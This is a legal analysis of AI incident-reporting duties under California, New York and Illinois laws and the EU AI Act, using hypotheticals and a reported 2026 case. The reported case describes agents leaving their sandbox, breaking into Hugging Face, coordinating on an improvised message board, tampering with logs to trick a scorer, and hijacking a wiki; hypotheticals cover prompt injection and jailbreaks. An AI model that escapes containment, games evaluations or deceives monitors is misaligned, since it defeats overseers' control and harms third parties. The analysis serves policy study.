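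A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

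The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

One injured person is enough in the categories of theft or tampering and loss of control, where the threshold of 50 people does not apply. But none of the laws defines "loss of control", so that category is hard to apply to a model that an attacker has manipulated.

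### Deadlines, contents and penalties

New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set shorter deadlines than California's law and higher fines for repeated violations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
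| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
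| Contents | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | The same | The date, why the event qualifies and a short description; the state's form also covers internal use |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |
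| Publication | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Reports exempt; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Reports exempt; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |

Only California's law is in force so far. Most of the Illinois Act takes effect in 2027, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

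Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking these fines.

New York nearly adopted California's 15-day deadline too. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it, along with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard, which makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting until an investigation has removed every doubt.

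All three laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". This rule applies only if there is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four categories require that someone has come to harm. A developer that notices a user preparing an attack with a jailbroken model would therefore probably have no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

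### Three cases that developers would not have to report

Suppose three things happen with one developer's frontier model in the same month. A planted email makes an insurance company's AI assistant send a stranger the records of 40,000 customers. A chemistry student jailbreaks the model and gets working instructions for a nerve agent, but never uses them. A criminal gang jailbreaks the model and uses it to shut down a shipping company's computers, which costs $400 million but injures nobody.

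The developer would not have to report any of the three. The table gives the words that exclude them.

| Category | Leaked customer records | Unused weapon instructions | $400 million cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft or tampering | The stranger got customer records, not "model weights" | The student used the model without touching its "model weights" | The gang did not touch the "model weights" either |
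| Catastrophic harm | The damage is far below "one billion dollars" | There is no "harm" | The damage is below "one billion dollars" |
| Loss of control | No "death or bodily injury" | No "death or bodily injury" | No "death or bodily injury" |
| Deception | The model did not deceive "the frontier developer" | The student deceived the model, but the model deceived nobody | The gang deceived the model, but the model deceived nobody |

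The leak would still be a personal data breach, so the insurer might have to notify customers and authorities under the laws that would have applied to a real EchoLeak attack. The state AI laws would add no reporting duty. But if an injection physically hurt someone, the developer might have to report a loss of control. This could happen if a planted message led a hospital's assistant to change a patient's dose and she became ill. A regulator could argue that a model following a stranger's instructions is out of its developer's control, though the developer could reply that "loss of control" refers to a model acting on its own.

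The nerve agent instructions come closest to the danger the laws describe, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon as one of three kinds of conduct. But the developer doesn't have to report the risk the student has created unless it leads to harm. Neither the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI nor the one that led to the Fable 5 export order would be reportable today. Even if the student used the nerve agent and killed ten people, the catastrophic harm category would not naturally apply, because its threshold is 50. The developer would have to report the deaths only if a jailbreak counts as a loss of control.

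The cyberattack might fall outside the definition even if it had cost $1.5 billion, which would pass the financial threshold. The gang was directing the model, as GTG-1002's operators did, so the attack may not count as having "no meaningful human oversight". A developer could therefore avoid having to report an attack because the criminals supervised its model closely, even though the victim's losses would be the same.

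A state could answer that the jailbroken model was "evading the control of its frontier developer", wording that can apply even if a human was supervising it. That reading is possible, but "evading" better describes a model that escapes by itself than one that a user has tricked. The damage must also come from a single incident. Thirty separate break-ins that each cost $50 million would total $1.5 billion, but the developer could argue that none of them came close to the threshold.

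### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, in a case where no outside attacker had manipulated the models. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks and put the models in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet.

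According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models began getting onto the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test they were taking. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems and obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data, and four private collections of code. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack.

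According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the agents out, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its role on 21 July.

In May an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation, but they advised that it could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

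This was clearly a security incident for Hugging Face, because intruders had read confidential data and changed its systems. It is much less clear whether OpenAI had to report a *critical safety incident* to California.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Soon after the announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reporting was arguably not required. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They found some doubt about whether each of that category's three conditions was met.

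The first requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible because the models had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every means they had to solve the task, and in July there was no public evidence of whether they had tried to hide their actions.

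Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provided better evidence in August with *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. In a summary, Greenblatt says that agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Logs are a form of monitoring, and trying to falsify them is hard to describe as anything but deception. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than escape the company's supervision, but this condition now looks likely to be met.

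The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set exercises, not an attack on a real company. Their reading is better, because if every evaluation were exempt, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything its models did before release. Some of the agents' earlier misuse of the same software also took place during training, outside any evaluation.

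The last condition, that the deception demonstrate a *materially increased* catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of killing dozens of people or causing a billion dollars in damage.

The counterargument is that this condition concerns risk, so an incident can meet it without causing serious damage. The models carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that the abilities they showed represented "a critical shift in the security landscape". Less than a month after its staff described the breach at a security conference, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold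 and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026). Astra was not one of the two models in the break-in, so this is only indirect evidence, but it makes a much worse attack easier to foresee.

California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke more than two weeks before the independent investigators published their evidence about the logs. The office does not have the final say, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach.

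The case that OpenAI had to report is stronger on the evidence now available than it was in July, but a court could reasonably decide either way. Under New York's "reasonable belief" standard, OpenAI could not have waited for proof that its agents had been deceptive, but it would still have been unclear how much extra risk is "material".

If the breach was reportable, California's 15-day reporting period would have run from about 20 July to 4 August. OpenAI had told the public by then, and its later technical report contained far more than the short statement the law requires, so the state probably lost little information. But OpenAI chose to publish, and another company might have stayed silent. The agents' attack was also unusually likely to become public because the victim had already announced it.

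### Why the threshold is so high

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was broader than the current law. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, after lawmakers softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED.

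The reporting duty was part of that compromise. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the September 2025 amendments included limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A press release on the California State Senate's website had described the duty more broadly, as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning deaths or injuries.

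New York narrowed its definition as well. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, defined a "safety incident" by "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The events it listed included a model acting autonomously in a way its user had not requested. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description, though OpenAI could still have disputed that it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

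There are good reasons for a high threshold apart from industry pressure. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to track serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. Harm is also easier to establish than risk, because a company can check whether someone was injured. All the disagreement about Hugging Face has come from the only category that does not depend on harm.

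But the threshold fits the law's purpose poorly. According to the findings, timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence needed for future regulation. Reports filed only after a death or a disaster provide very little evidence about emerging risks.

### The case for reporting before harm

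Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only events that kill people or cause enormous damage, they will mostly tell the government things it already knows. They also see the deception category as circular. A company must know whether its model was deceptive, and whether the event increased the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether to report, but officials often need the report to answer those questions.

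They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. These criteria would probably cover the jailbreak that gave the student nerve agent instructions, if experts had not expected the model to be able to give that help, but they would not cover one that produced a rude poem.

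A wider duty would put a greater burden on companies, but an initial report under the state laws is only a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena would keep that report brief, let companies report less urgent events periodically, and reserve demanding disclosures for the worst cases. Their strongest concern about the burden is that a company might test its models less thoroughly to avoid finding anything it would have to report, so they would set minimum requirements for risk assessments.

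Under the current laws, authorities already receive some information before harm occurs. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A summary of an assessment of OpenAI's research model could therefore have reached the state even if the breach did not have to be reported. California also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they warn authorities of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can give a warning before anyone is hurt, when their employer may still have no duty to report.

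New York has the most room to improve its law without new legislation. Its new office can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including more information after a critical safety incident. For example, it could require developers to explain how they detected the incident and whether there were earlier warnings. It would be harder for the office to require reports of jailbreaks that harm nobody, because the statute defines what counts as an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of an incident.

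OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models that did not trigger the law. In September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. A pact could take effect sooner than new legislation, but a company could presumably decline to join it.

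### What the public can see

No report filed under these laws appears to have become public. New York and Illinois have not started collecting them. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state has received any. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries from 1 January 2027. They will combine and anonymise the reports, so they are unlikely to describe any incident in detail, but even a count would be useful. If the office reviewed no critical safety incidents in a year when models from several companies broke into other organisations, legislators would have clear evidence of how little the definition covers.

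California and Illinois can share critical safety incident reports with the federal government, but their laws don't give them a similar power to share summaries of risks from internal use. New York's office can share both. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security.

### What the federal bills would change

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

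These powers would make the government less dependent on incident reports, but some of the bills would handle a case like Hugging Face better than others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. That alone would not have stopped the breach, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have noticed the warnings in May and June. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving a victim like Hugging Face a remedy that the state reporting laws do not provide. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

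None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Each state can let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits. If the federal rule were weaker, developers would therefore have to follow both federal and state rules, unless Congress overrode the state laws.

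## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a much lower threshold than the US state laws, because a single death or serious injury can be enough to require a report. Its reportable event is the "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an AI system's failure is a serious incident if it causes one of four harms, even indirectly:

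1. a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition applies whether the failure began with an attack, a bug or a careless user. It does not list data leaks or jailbreaks, so either counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. The third harm matters most for prompt injection, because a manipulated system can break discrimination law without injuring anyone or losing any data.

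### Two duties and their start dates

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put these systems on the market. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Providers report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, or in some cases to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

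Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. These developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

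Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act that is separate from the proposed GDPR changes, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to before then, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the same dates.

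A company that breaks either duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires developers of *models* to report serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*. The Commission acknowledges this gap and refers developers to its guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI has signed the entire Code.

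The Code's ninth safety commitment sets deadlines that Article 55 lacks. They run from when the developer learns of the incident.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems, under Article 73 | General-purpose models, under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Infringement affecting people in several EU countries ("widespread infringement") | 2 days | No separate deadline |
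| Serious cybersecurity breach | No such category | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category is the Code's most important addition. According to act legal, it includes the theft of model weights and cyberattacks. A developer that signed the Code would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. It is less clear whether the category covers an attack that outsiders carry out with a jailbroken model, as GTG-1002 did. The word "cyberattacks" is broad enough, but a developer could argue that it refers only to breaches of the developer's own security.

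The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also explain how the developer is responding and what it recommends that the authorities do. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

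The complete report must also include a root cause analysis describing the model's harmful outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any "failures or circumventions" of its safeguards. An injection or jailbreak would have to appear here. This analysis is far more than the short statement California requires, and it would give authorities information about the model that a victim's breach notice usually cannot. The developer must also include any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

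Developers who sign the Code also agree to look for incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources they must monitor, and they must give users and other companies a way to report problems. The Code's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, justifies this on the grounds that the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. The preamble also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers less reluctant to file one in doubtful cases.

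### Attacks, misuse and indirect causes

The Commission's draft guidance explains how to apply Article 73 to high-risk systems. The Act required a final version by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). There still seems to be no final version.

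Under the draft, a system's failure causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the failure. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The provider still has a duty to report even if a person made the final decision.

The draft limits the reporting duty to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". It does not discuss attackers, so a provider could argue that an instruction planted by an attacker is unexpected use and need not be reported.

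That argument is weak. The person who plants an instruction is usually not a user of the system, and the user may be operating it correctly when the attack happens. Article 15 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, so providers can hardly call such attacks unforeseeable. The Commission should say so in the final guidance, because prompt injection is too common to leave the point to inference.

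### A recruitment system that follows planted instructions

Suppose a supermarket chain in Ghent hires warehouse staff with a CV-screening system made by a company in Dublin. An indirect prompt injection makes the system reject applicants whose names suggest North African origin. It rejects 600 people over three weeks before a recruiter notices the pattern on Monday 6 March 2028.

This is very probably a serious incident. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in hiring. Under the Commission's draft, the fundamental rights category covers only significant interference "on a large scale", but one of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Six hundred rejections should be enough to meet that threshold. If the injection had blocked only two applicants, they could still sue the supermarket, but the Dublin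 company might have nothing to report.

The supermarket must inform the Dublin company immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft's interpretation. It must also inform the authorities. If the company does not answer within 24 hours, the supermarket takes over its reporting duties. If the company does answer in time, it must report to the Belgian authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the rejections, and by 21 March at the latest if the 15 days run from the recruiter's discovery. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the amended text, allows the company to send an incomplete report first.

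If the injection also affected applicants in other countries, the two-day deadline for a widespread infringement might apply. It applies only if the infringement harms people's "collective interests". The draft's examples of such interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether equal treatment in hiring would count.

The company must tell the authority before making any change, including a repair, that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates and changes to log files. In an injection case, the planted text and the record of what the system read are most of the evidence, so the company should copy both before changing anything. In the meantime, the supermarket can stop the harm by switching the system off.

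If the Dublin company built its product on another developer's general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, that developer may also have to report to the AI Office once it learns that its model contributed to the incident. If the injection altered applicants' records, the supermarket may also have to report a personal data breach under the GDPR.

A leak is harder to classify. If the injection had sent the 600 CVs to a stranger, that would have been a personal data breach. Because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, the leak might also have been a serious incident, but only if somebody had infringed an obligation, for example by failing to secure the data properly. A breach alone does not prove an infringement, since a company can suffer one despite good security.

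### A jailbreak that produces only text

Suppose a man in Lisbon jailbreaks a leading chatbot and gets reliable instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, but only reads them.

The developer does not have to report this as a serious incident. The definition covers a failure that "leads to" harm, and here nobody has died or fallen ill, and none of the other three harms has occurred. The Code also sets no deadline for reporting a dangerous capability that nobody has used. The developer might list the jailbreak as a near miss in a later report about a related incident, but a near miss does not require its own report. The AI Office might also learn of the jailbreak indirectly. Under the Code, developers report how they assess and control their models' risks, and a serious jailbreak would be a good reason to revise that assessment.

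The position changes once somebody is badly hurt. If the man used the instructions and one person died, the developer would have ten days to report, whereas the US state laws might not require a report. The definition includes indirect causes, so the developer could not easily avoid reporting by arguing that the man, not the model, caused the death. The Code's root cause analysis would also make little sense if incidents involving deliberate circumvention did not count.

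The AI Act therefore requires developers to report more jailbreaks than the state laws do, but still only after harm has occurred. An authority would get earlier warning of the Lisbon jailbreak only if the developer chose to report it.

### When another law already requires a report

Article 73 narrows the duty for some providers that must already report incidents under another EU law. If that law's reporting duties are equivalent, the AI Act requires a provider of a system for one of the listed high-risk uses to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices.

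The Commission's draft names several equivalent laws. Those for critical infrastructure include NIS2. For credit scoring by financial firms, the equivalent is DORA, which covers the financial sector's digital resilience.

Suppose a planted instruction causes an AI system to wreck substation equipment that will take years to replace. An energy company that built the system for its own use would report the damage under NIS2 and would not have to report it again under the AI Act. But if the system had chosen which areas to cut off in a way that discriminated against poor households, the company would also have to report the discrimination under the AI Act.

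The draft's exemption is less convincing when a software supplier made the system. Article 73 narrows the duty only for *providers* that another law covers, whereas the draft treats whole sectors as covered. A supplier outside NIS2 could read the draft and report nothing, even though the Act's wording suggests it must report. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the draft's statement elsewhere that a provider should treat some disruptions reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act.

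Companies may still have to file several reports about one event. The draft mentions possible overlaps with the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, which are to be explained later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where companies could submit the notices required by the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and some other laws. The proposal would not merge the laws' definitions or thresholds, and it did not cover the AI Act's serious incident reports. The supermarket in Ghent could have used the entry point to report a data breach, but the Dublin company would still have had to report the discrimination separately.

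The entry point is not yet law, and its design may change, since the member states want national entry points instead.

### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

The first public cases to test Article 55 arose during AI companies' own testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests. Arnold and Llerena describe OpenAI's agents as acting in unanticipated ways. Nobody outside the companies had injected instructions into the models or jailbroken them, so these cases are relevant here mainly as examples of how the reporting duty works.

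OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not file a formal report about a second case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September. Independent researchers had found that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

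Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a filing about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying, less specifically, that he had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, so he may have meant the one about Hugging Face.

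Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly, which is defensible on the text of the Act. The agents made about 18,000 posts on the wiki over two months, but nobody has shown that they stole anything or hurt anyone, and The Next Web points out that misbehaviour without measurable harm has no clear reporting deadline. The wiki's owner might disagree, since strangers' software had taken control of the site. The takeover was a security incident, but the Code's deadlines depend on whether it was a *serious* cybersecurity breach, which is unresolved.

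Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, so even a strict duty to report would not have helped the AI Office until the researchers published their findings or told OpenAI.

### The Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described requests to the developers of the most advanced models without naming any companies. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape from.

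A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called this an investigation. Bloomberg had just reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission had not announced any by 6 December. It also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

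### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the German think tank cep, argues that this exemption covers the breach because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. It adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to developers of models already on the market.

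Other lawyers disagree. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the breach, although a similar future breach might not be reportable. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act's preamble gives this some support. It treats a model as outside the market if the company uses it for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

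The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but the company intended its test to stay in a sandbox. A court would have to stretch the definition to cover an escape that OpenAI was trying to prevent.

cep has the better reading of the reporting duty for the unreleased model. Its argument is weaker for the breach as a whole, because two models took part and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for testing before release would not cover that model's part in the attack. OpenAI's report of the breach does not settle whether it had to report, because a company can report an incident without accepting that it has a duty to do so.

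The Commission may not need to show that the companies had to report the incidents. It could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg. The Code supports this approach because its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot remove an exemption that the Act grants, so the companies would have a serious defence if the Commission relied on the Code alone.
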